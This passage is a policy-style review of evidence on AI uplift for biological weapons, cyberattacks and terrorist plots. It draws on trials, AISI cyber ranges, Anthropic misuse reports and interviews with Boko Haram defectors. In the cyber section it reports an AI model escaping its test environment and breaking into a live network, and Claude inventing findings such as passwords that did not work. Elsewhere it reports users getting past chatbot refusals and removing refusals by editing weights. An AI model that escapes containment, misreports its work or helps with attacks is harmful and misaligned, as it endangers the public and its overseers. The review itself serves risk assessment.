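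The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices asked poor questions, ignored good answers or chose the wrong one when several models disagreed, so their final answers left out some of what the models could have contributed. A more capable model may not fix this by itself, but a person who learned to trust the model more would do better on these tests immediately.

Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights (Gupta and colleagues) tested whether an AI model helped people plan entire attacks. They recruited people with minimal training, which for biology meant at least one relevant university-level course but no finished degree. Each participant received a fictional attacker's life story and a scenario meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group planned with the model, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day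 and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

The graders sometimes rated the AI-assisted plans as highly as instruction from an experienced teacher with a PhD. Yet Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material gain over public tools only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. An expert-sounding plan adds little if people can write one nearly as good with a search engine. However, nobody had a second day without the model, so any improvement in the revised plans could come partly from the extra time.

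Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the newest trial. Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, tested whether its new model, Beam, would help a novice more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Ten people used each model. They had no scientific education and were given five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus. An expert graded the plans against 14 criteria and gave extra credit for how far each plan got before it failed.

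Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average falls to about 1.1. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial was too small to support that, with only twenty people, and it had no internet-only group. One good plan from ten people is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Averages and medians also understate the risk, because if many people try, a rare success could be enough for a disaster.

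It is unclear whether Kimi K3 had more knowledge than Beam. On a written test about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, Beam scored 61 per cent and Kimi K3 scored 60 per cent, both nearly double the human expert benchmark of 31 per cent. But in a separate test, Beam refused 64.6 per cent of high-risk requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9 per cent. If refusals explain part of the gap in the trial, that gap would shrink if someone modified Beam's weights to remove its refusals.

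### Tacit knowledge and bad advice

People often attribute the gap between written and laboratory tests to tacit knowledge. A novice can read a description of unhealthy cells and still be unable to recognise them. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because they could watch somebody do the work. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that AI mainly helps with digital tasks, and that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers.

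Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published by SecureBio in October 2026, object that the term combines skills that take days to learn with others that take years. Some tacit knowledge is muscle memory, some is expert judgement that nobody has bothered to write down, and some exists only in a team whose members know different things. They estimate how long each kind of skill takes to acquire:

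| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as handling small volumes of liquid and keeping things sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in the right order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures that have documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
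| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people have. They point to the 7,500 students, some still at school, who compete each year to engineer biological systems. But those students have teachers and teammates who can correct them, which a secretive attacker lacks. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed even though the group had trained scientists.

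The laboratory trial partly supports Jia and colleagues. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices did it using only the internet. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder, and DNA assembly begins with a problem that requires no manual skill.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND study by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published in November 2026, examined that problem. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and the right way to join them. Rodriguez and colleagues went through the participants' notebooks and found that just 29 people had a design that could have worked. Many had asked for several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Hong and colleagues had counted 56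 people in the AI group as having asked for the correct materials. Because only 12 of them succeeded, clumsy laboratory work had looked like the main obstacle.

Of those 29, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. If all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had started with a workable design and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since people who got the design right may also have been better at the laboratory work. But much of what had looked like a lack of manual skill resulted from bad advice, as the models frequently recommended the wrong pieces. Finishing this task was also the only one of the 22 steps at which the AI group did worse than the people who had only the internet.

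Such mistakes are hard for novices to catch. Many written tests use questions that experts wrote in technical language, and a novice may not know how to ask them or when to doubt the answer. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Four in ten never showed the model a photograph of their work. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

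Scoring also affects the results, because giving credit for partial progress tends to reveal an effect of AI that all-or-nothing scoring misses. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer and found a large effect. Reflection AI's test also involved only writing, yet almost everyone scored zero on it, just as almost everyone failed to complete the three central tasks in the laboratory. The finished product is what matters for public safety, but partial progress may be an early sign that more people will soon be able to finish.

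### Who gains most

Companies and researchers have mostly tested novices, but novices may not gain the most from AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology could benefit more, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Scientists from a related field could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists would mainly save time. A state weapons programme might gain little relative to its existing abilities, though even a small improvement could matter given its staff and equipment.

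That is plausible, and it fits Righetti's estimate that most of the risk with capable AI would come from science and engineering graduates, but the trials haven't properly tested it. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice. Gupta and colleagues excluded both complete beginners and people with more than basic training. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a computer security trial with a better design, which sorted 157 people into tiers of skill to compare how much each tier gained.

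The closest evidence on trained biologists comes from legitimate research. Chan and colleagues describe a system of AI agents that planned gene-editing experiments, which junior researchers then carried out successfully. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that such researchers can use AI well but not how much the AI helped. Groups can also pool what they gain from AI, since one member might be good at questioning a model and another at laboratory work.

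### From mid-2025 models to those of late 2026

Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which developers have since replaced several times. The trial is therefore weak evidence about AI assistance today, though it is good evidence about assistance in the summer of 2025. It was still the randomised laboratory trial that Chan and colleagues relied on when they reviewed the field in September 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

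There is reason to think a repeat would find more uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that current models can accurately guide a user through an entire procedure for making a live virus. Scores on written tests have also risen. In the original Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on solving laboratory problems, the best model scored 43.8 per cent and expert virologists 22.1. By November 2026, the best open-weight model in Reflection AI's comparison scored 56.4 per cent on a newer, text-only version, against 21.1 for experts. The two versions are not directly comparable, but anyone can now download a model that far outscores specialists on such questions.

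It is hard to infer risk from higher benchmark scores. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many standard questions no longer distinguish one model from another. Recent progress has come mainly on the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real-world danger, which is more worrying than progress on easy ones. But mid-2025 models had also outscored experts, and their users still gained little in the laboratory.

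Better advice would remove the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues identified, but it wouldn't improve anyone's manual skills. Robots might do some of the manual work instead. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions that successfully directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. An attacker would need access to such a robot, so this mostly helps people who already have a laboratory or can pay for one. Reflection AI has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models. Until somebody publishes a large trial with models from 2026, the best-supported view is that uplift for novices has probably grown since mid-2025, though nobody has measured by how much.

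### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models that learn from biological data rather than ordinary text. They predict how a protein will fold or propose new proteins and stretches of DNA, and scientists use them to develop drugs and vaccines. They could in principle help somebody make a pathogen worse than anything in nature, whereas chatbots mainly help people repeat what experts can already do.

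AI design tools are still far from creating a dangerous new pathogen by themselves. Chan and colleagues found no published case in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then worked in a laboratory. The 16 viruses that AI designed at Stanford infect only bacteria. A new sequence would need many other properties to be a dangerous pathogen, such as the ability to spread between people. Designs often fail, so somebody has to make and test them. For now the risk comes mainly from skilled groups, although Bengio and colleagues note that general-purpose AI agents can increasingly operate biological design tools for people who couldn't use them alone.

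Biological AI tools are less tightly controlled than chatbots. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 such tools in 76 countries. Its compilers examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5 per cent of those they considered potentially dangerous were fully open source. The developers of one leading tool left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers restored a modest part of the missing ability by training it further. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

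## AI in cyberattacks by criminals and other small groups

In the laboratory trials, AI could only advise, and a person had to do the work by hand. A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so an AI agent can both explain it and carry it out. The evidence therefore includes real attacks as well as tests.

### The stages of an attack

Most intrusions follow a similar sequence. The table gives a slightly shortened version of the one in Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). The last column comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes a spying operation that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic discovered the operation in September 2025 and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

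| Stage | What the attacker does | Who did it in the 2025 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Finds out what computers the target has and where they are weak | AI, after people had chosen the target |
| Entry | Gets into a first machine | AI found a flaw and wrote the code to exploit it; a person approved the attack |
| Foothold | Makes sure of keeping that access | AI |
| Wider permissions | Collects passwords and administrator rights | AI |
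| Spreading | Moves on to other machines | AI, after a person had approved the use of stolen passwords |
| Goal | Steals data, or does whatever else the attacker came for | AI searched and sorted the data; a person approved what to take |

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the results in two to ten minutes. If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many intrusions, provided the AI's work is good enough to use. Claude's work often wasn't good enough, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. People therefore had to check what it reported. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

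Booz Allen, a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, says that a leading AI model can now complete every stage of a cyberattack without help. It cites a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In that incident, an AI model found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network.

Cyberattackers avoid several of the obstacles that defeated Aum Shinrikyo, because they need no pathogen, laboratory or delivery device. Many of their tools are free, and the spies in the 2025 campaign relied overwhelmingly on open-source security programs. A failed attempt is a small setback and the result is usually clear within seconds, whereas a novice growing cells may lose days if they die. An AI agent can also attack many targets at once. If an attack has a 5 per cent chance of working against any one company,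 and the attempts are independent, attacking thirty companies gives a 79 per cent chance of getting into at least one.

The remaining obstacles are mostly in causing the harm itself. Stealing data doesn't kill anyone, so to cause mass casualties an attacker would have to disrupt something that people's lives depend on, such as hospitals or a power grid, and keep it disrupted while engineers tried to restore it.

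### The UK's hardest test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building the range with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in.

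The models started with network access but no passwords, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts the cost of the fastest run at about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

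*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated security software was running, but no security team, human or AI, was there to notice an intruder and respond. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines' security updates dated from before September 2026. A network setup mistake also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The test is therefore better evidence of what these models can do inside a network than of how well they can break into one.

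Other conditions may have made the task harder than a criminal's. Nobody guided the models, and AISI thinks that human help, a larger budget or better supporting software could have improved the results. The network had no real employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines. The models also had to break into this particular network, while a criminal who wants money can look for a weaker target. The perfect score shows that they could break into this network reliably, but not how they would perform against a different network or an alert security team.

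In the spring, the best models had struggled with a much easier range, a small and weakly defended network with a planted route of 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI found that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Within about eight months, models went from sometimes completing attacks on a weakly defended network to consistently completing them on a hardened one.

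AISI also estimates the length of the security tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task models could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months by February 2026. Task length would grow nearly threefold a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

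OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest-risk category, and AISI says its results support that rating. By OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy mainly tests the second ability. Irregular, an outside evaluator, found clearer limits on the first. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the most difficult ones.

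### Attacks on real targets

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude scanned thousands of possible entry points, helped break into networks and sorted the stolen files. It also analysed victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the data rather than locking the victims' computers, so the hospitals could presumably keep working.

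This criminal apparently got into more organisations than the state-sponsored spies did, probably because the criminal took whatever was easy to reach while the spies wanted particular targets. Being free to choose easy targets is an advantage small groups have in cybercrime. The smallest of the ransoms would pay for more than 400 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in the AISI test, although a criminal would first need an equally capable model that would not refuse to help.

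Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by that year every type of attacker it investigated had adopted the spies' way of working. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login credentials from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In the spring, a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media organisations for a month, using access to Claude stolen from Anthropic's customers. The activist found a new way into websites, used it on at least four, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

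Anthropic says that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. That is a plausible judgement, but nobody can test it by rerunning the attacks without AI. ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale before it had AI agents. Anthropic also sees only what happens on its own models. The cases involve theft and extortion, and the closest to physical control was a claim by hackers that they could alter the current in electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

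Anthropic chose these cases because they were new and striking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds were used to write malicious software, but only 54 (6.5 per cent) were used to move between machines inside a network. Most attackers were therefore using AI to prepare for attacks. The AISI test suggests that newer models are now good at moving through networks, the stage where criminals had used AI least.

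The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found only a weak link between attackers' technical skill and the rest of the score (r = 0.28). This fits the idea that AI makes skill less important, but it doesn't show that unskilled attackers now succeed as often as skilled ones, because the score measures how worrying an attacker's use of Claude was rather than whether the attack worked.

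### More flaws and less time to fix them

Other defenders besides the makers of Firefox are using AI to find flaws. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites one count of 97,664 newly discovered flaws in public records between January and mid-November 2026, roughly double the 48,150 in all of 2025. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck told The Register that AI was behind most of what the firm was seeing. Anthropic's programme accounts for only 442 of the year's flaws, so the many other people and companies now searching with AI found most of them. Some of the rise has nothing to do with AI. The Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, notes that more organisations are now allowed to issue the official identifiers for flaws.

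Newly recorded flaws were already in the software, and recording them lets people fix them. VulnCheck finds that attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, but with twice as many flaws recorded, that steady share means nearly 1,400 exploited flaws rather than about 670. Google's researchers count far fewer exploited flaws but also found a rise. Greig's *Google* (2026), a news report on their findings, gives 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, making the monthly rate about two-thirds higher in 2026.

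So far, AI seems to have helped people find flaws more than exploit them. A VulnCheck researcher drew that conclusion in July in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), which reported the firm's figures. Google's researchers think exploitation is rising mainly because attackers are making faster use of flaws that are already public, rather than because of a large number of secret ones. But attackers are also looking for secret flaws. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, at least two of them undergraduates, who left Claude searching network equipment for flaws and collected more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

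Once a software flaw is published, attackers try to exploit it before users install the repair. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation begins within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Another firm, VulnCheck, published flaws in OpenEMR, free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for patients' records. Attacks on VulnCheck's decoy servers began within 24 hours, and more than 1,000 followed in 23 days, from 12 internet addresses (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). It is unclear whether the attackers used AI, but a few people were evidently enough to carry out the attacks.

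Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, write that since April AI has found software flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. Microsoft fixed 622 in its monthly release for July. Google's researchers counted 5,045 new disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, so a team that could only just check them all in January would, at the same pace, have checked fewer than half in August. Outages in November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator suggest that hurried repairs are breaking systems.

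### Giving defenders the strongest models first

Developers can try to give defenders an advantage by letting them use a new model before anyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Guru and colleagues say the programme also gave the company time to study how the model could be misused and design safeguards before a wider release. Under a separate scheme, Anthropic lets approved security workers keep using its models for tasks that attackers and defenders both do.

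By September 2026, Anthropic had found no one using Mythos or Fable, its most capable models, for malicious hacking. The restrictions on these models may have worked, criminals may have found weaker models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Criminals did want access. One Russian-speaking hacker or group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days while trying unsuccessfully to reach an unreleased Claude model.

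The head start lasts only until somebody else offers a similar model with fewer restrictions. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's tests that same spring. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on AISI's security tests, and AISI later found a smaller gap. If a lag of 6 to 10 months applied to Mythos Preview, an equally capable model would become available for anyone to download between October 2026 and February 2027. But AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will make as large a jump.

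The benefit also depends on who can use the extra time. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair the flaws Mythos Preview found. A small clinic that runs OpenEMR can't do that, so it relies on volunteers or a supplier to repair the software, and then has to install the update before an attacker exploits the flaw.

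## How armed groups and lone attackers have used AI

Most of the hackers Anthropic has caught wanted money or data. Researchers know much less about people who use AI to kill, because armed groups publish their propaganda but not their planning. The most detailed evidence comes from Juelich's study of Boko Haram, which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published on 10 July 2026.

### Boko Haram's AI units

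Boko Haram's insurgency in Nigeria and its neighbours has killed about 43,000 people. The movement's two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's international network, and JAS, which goes by the initials of Boko Haram's original Arabic name.

According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews in north-eastern Nigeria with 27 people who had left the two factions. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, says the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says she had worked on the case for almost a decade and people still needed a lot of persuading to talk.

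Former ISWAP members told Juelich that foreign operatives linked to the Islamic State visited their camps repeatedly between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. One session brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters, and a trainee remembered seeing the chatbots projected on a big screen. The trainers supplied laptops, encrypted connections and paid accounts, and kept giving advice afterwards. JAS members also reported training, through different jihadist contacts. Juelich infers that the Islamic State has probably trained its other affiliates too, since it routinely passes technical skills between its branches, but her interviewees came only from the two Nigerian factions.

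Both factions then set up dedicated AI teams. Each had between five and 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The teams worked behind the front line with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and taught some commanders to use the tools themselves. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and passed their questions up the chain of command. This arrangement makes the skill harder to destroy, because a team with shared accounts and helpers abroad can replace someone who knows how to question a chatbot more easily than it can replace a bomb maker, as the Islamic State found in Mosul.

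Before an attack, the teams asked AI chatbots to identify captured military equipment and to help them repair weapons, improve explosives and plan the assault. During the fighting they asked for advice on changing tactics, and afterwards they used them to review what had gone wrong. They also asked about logistics and how to keep their activities secret. The chatbots sometimes refused, but former members said trained users could get past the refusals.

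One former fighter said his group had once sent 200 men into battle because it had plenty, and 60 died. With AI's help, he said, the group learned that 20 were sometimes enough. A group that loses fewer fighters can attack more often and for longer, even if no single attack is deadlier for its victims.

In the best-known example, ISWAP fighters used a chatbot to work out how to jump motorcycles over the trenches around army bases, which they had been unable to cross. They had seen a film in which motorcycles jumped over bridges, so they told the chatbot which machines they had and how far they needed to jump, and it gave them a list of steps. Mechanics modified the motorcycles and the riders practised. "The next time we attacked, we could jump," a former member told Juelich, in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot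 for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died in the training and eight made the jump.

Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." But the motorcycle riders evidently still needed a lot of trial and error. To carry out the chatbot's plan, the group relied on its own mechanics, a practice ground and men it was willing to lose. A lone attacker with the same plan would have had none of these.

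### What the interviews can establish

Press reports give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, France 24 dates the last to mid-2025, and the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) puts them in 2025 and 2026. Juelich writes that she conducted them in summer 2025 and early 2026. The earlier dates seem to come from confusing the interviews with the events discussed in them. According to eNCA, the study covers the use of AI from 2023 through 2024, and only one man could speak about 2025.

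The men were therefore describing models that are now two or three years old. OpenAI and Anthropic say their safeguards have improved since then, and Juelich did not test whether the same tactics would still work. But the models are also far more capable now, so a group that can still get past the safeguards would get better help. The study can't show which change matters more.

Juelich's interviews are strong evidence that the two factions adopted AI and organised themselves around it. The factions are rivals with separate trainers, yet their former members described much the same arrangements. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own work had begun to find. The people Juelich spoke to were also well placed to know, which matters when a group keeps a tool from its ordinary fighters.

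The study is much weaker evidence about results. In *The handler was the app*, Ingram, who used to run the US State Department's office for countering violent extremism, calls it "field testimony, not server logs". He takes the findings seriously but notes that nobody has examined the devices or proved that the fighters became more lethal. Memory may also mislead the people interviewed. A man who asked a chatbot about a weapon, practised, and later saw the weapon work better may credit the chatbot rather than the practice. Former members who agree to talk may also differ from those who don't.

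HSToday states that Juelich neither measured how much AI improved the group's abilities nor claimed that it made possible attacks that could not otherwise have happened. A passage that ASIS International quotes from the study makes a stronger claim, that improvements in recruitment, intelligence gathering and supply together allowed complex operations "impossible with any single enhancement alone". Modest help with every step can add up in this way, but testing the claim would require a comparison with similar attacks planned without AI, which the interviews don't provide.

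The comparison matters because ISWAP was changing in other ways. *Unseen advances, quiet offensives* (Samuel, 2025) counts more than 300 incidents in 2025 and at least 16 military bases overrun in the first half of the year, after a period of relative decline. Two years of AI training may not explain this rise. *ISWAP Raids in Northeastern Nigeria Upset Regional Status Quo* (Zenn, 2025) suggests that the group's motorcycle assaults and combat drones follow the example of jihadists in the Sahel, the region to the west and north. ISWAP may have got the idea from allies or a film, and the technique from a chatbot, mechanics or both. Nearly all of Juelich's interviewees had left before the 2025 raids, so they could say little about what caused them.

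### Lone attackers and small plots

Lone attackers have no AI unit or foreign trainers, but they can use a chatbot on a phone. In July 2025, using one to plan an attack still seemed rare. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, knew of one case in which someone had discussed planning an attack with a chatbot. He said the lack of others "could suggest the whole issue is overblown", according to Nair's report for the website LADbible.

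In 2026 the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova. It identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. The study is about whether AI helps to prepare violence, so it leaves out people who only made propaganda and examines twelve plots that chatbots had supported. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, had already reported a rise in plotters' use of AI. Plotters were using chatbots to learn faster, picture how an attack might unfold and get step-by-step instructions.

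Ingram reports that a broader tracker, kept by the campaign group Tech Against Terrorism, lists more than 30 public cases of AI assisting terrorism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. AI played some part in these attacks, but the figure doesn't show how many people would have lived if the attackers hadn't used it.

Counts like these would rise even if AI didn't help any attackers. As chatbots become an ordinary way to look things up, more attackers will have used one, and police find more chat histories once they know to look for them. The claim about misuse depends on whether, without AI, an attack would not have happened, would have come later or would have done less harm.

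The man who killed 14 people on Bourbon Street in New Orleans on 1 January 2025 almost certainly didn't need AI to do it. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) lists the attack among the year's AI-related incidents because he used Meta's AI-enabled smart glasses in preparing and carrying it out. But he killed most of his victims by driving a truck into a crowd, and an ordinary camera could have recorded the street beforehand.

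The explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025 is a more serious candidate. McElroy (2026) reports in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* that Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the blast. Subrahmanian and Byman cite a charge sheet, filed by Indian investigators in May 2026, that reportedly accuses the main suspect of learning from both YouTube and ChatGPT. If the charge sheet, which gives the prosecution's side, is right, AI was part of the preparation. It is harder to say that AI made the difference, because the videos might have been enough and there is no comparison group that used only the internet.

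In several other cases, too little information is public to judge AI's role. In late August 2026, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager suspected of planning a school attack motivated by extremist beliefs. They alleged that he had used AI in the potential planning, but have not disclosed what he asked or what he learned. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* suggests only that the perpetrators of attacks in Pirkkala, Finland, and in Florida may have used AI to plan them.

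A chatbot can also influence whether someone wants to attack. Hall knew of only one case. In 2021, after discussing his plan with a chatbot, Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow to Windsor Castle intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He already had a weapon and a target, so any effect the chatbot had was probably on his resolve.

A lawsuit in California alleges that Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, drove for an hour and a half to a storage site near Miami airport in September 2025, armed and in tactical gear. According to the suit, filed by his father, Gavalas believed that Google's Gemini was a conscious being in love with him, and that he had to intercept a truck carrying its robot body and destroy it, along with any witnesses. No truck came, and he killed himself three days later. Google says that Gemini told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. No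 court has ruled on the claims. If they are true, AI influenced events more in this case than in any of the bomb-making cases, though most definitions of terrorism would exclude Gavalas because he had no political cause.

Amodei worries that AI will give the ability to attack to people who already have the motive. So far, there is only modest evidence that it has done so for lone attackers, and none of these cases involves a biological or chemical weapon. The cases of Chail and Gavalas suggest that AI might also strengthen the motive, which tests for weapons knowledge in a model would not detect.

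There is no sign yet that AI has increased the number of attacks in Europe. EconoTimes' *EU Reports Find Younger Terror Suspects, Unprecedented AI Propaganda Use* gives European Commission figures of 120 terrorist incidents in 2023 and 58 in 2024. But those years come before nearly all the plots on ICCT's list, and wars, policing and politics can affect such totals far more than chatbots could. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 official reports by security services in 23 EU countries, most of them from 2025, and found that the threat had persisted but not fundamentally changed.

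### Propaganda and recruitment

Armed groups used AI for propaganda earlier and more openly than for planning. In a July 2026 brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the most thorough statement of the cautious view, Subrahmanian and Byman expect propaganda to remain one of the most important uses of AI for these groups. A group that wanted to reach foreigners once needed translators, designers and a way to distribute its material. With AI, a few people can now produce the same message in many languages and adjust it for different readers, appealing to religion in one version and to resentment of immigrants in another.

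The Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan has reportedly run AI courses for its propaganda staff since 2023. After the attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow in March 2024, it released deepfake news bulletins, and that May an artificial newsreader presented a report on an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan. An artificial presenter is useful because nobody can recognise and arrest him. Fabricated footage could do the most damage in the hours after an attack, when people are frightened and facts are scarce. It can do harm by confusing or angering people, even if few believe it for long.

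AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce, but nobody has shown that it has brought in many more recruits. AI-made videos are much easier to count than the people they have persuaded. Subrahmanian and Byman point out that most propaganda fails, that it competes with everything else online, and that extremist groups often repel the people they hope to attract. Social media companies also remove a lot of extremist propaganda. Meta says it has nearly 40,000 people working on safety and security, and no terrorist group has comparable expertise.

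AI might do more to draw people into extremism through conversation. People have often joined extremist movements through friends, relatives or a recruiter who took an interest in them. Subrahmanian and Byman fear that a chatbot could draw in an isolated person the same way, by answering his questions, confirming his grievances and keeping him company for months. They add that most isolated people never become terrorists, and that exposure to extremist material rarely leads to violence by itself.

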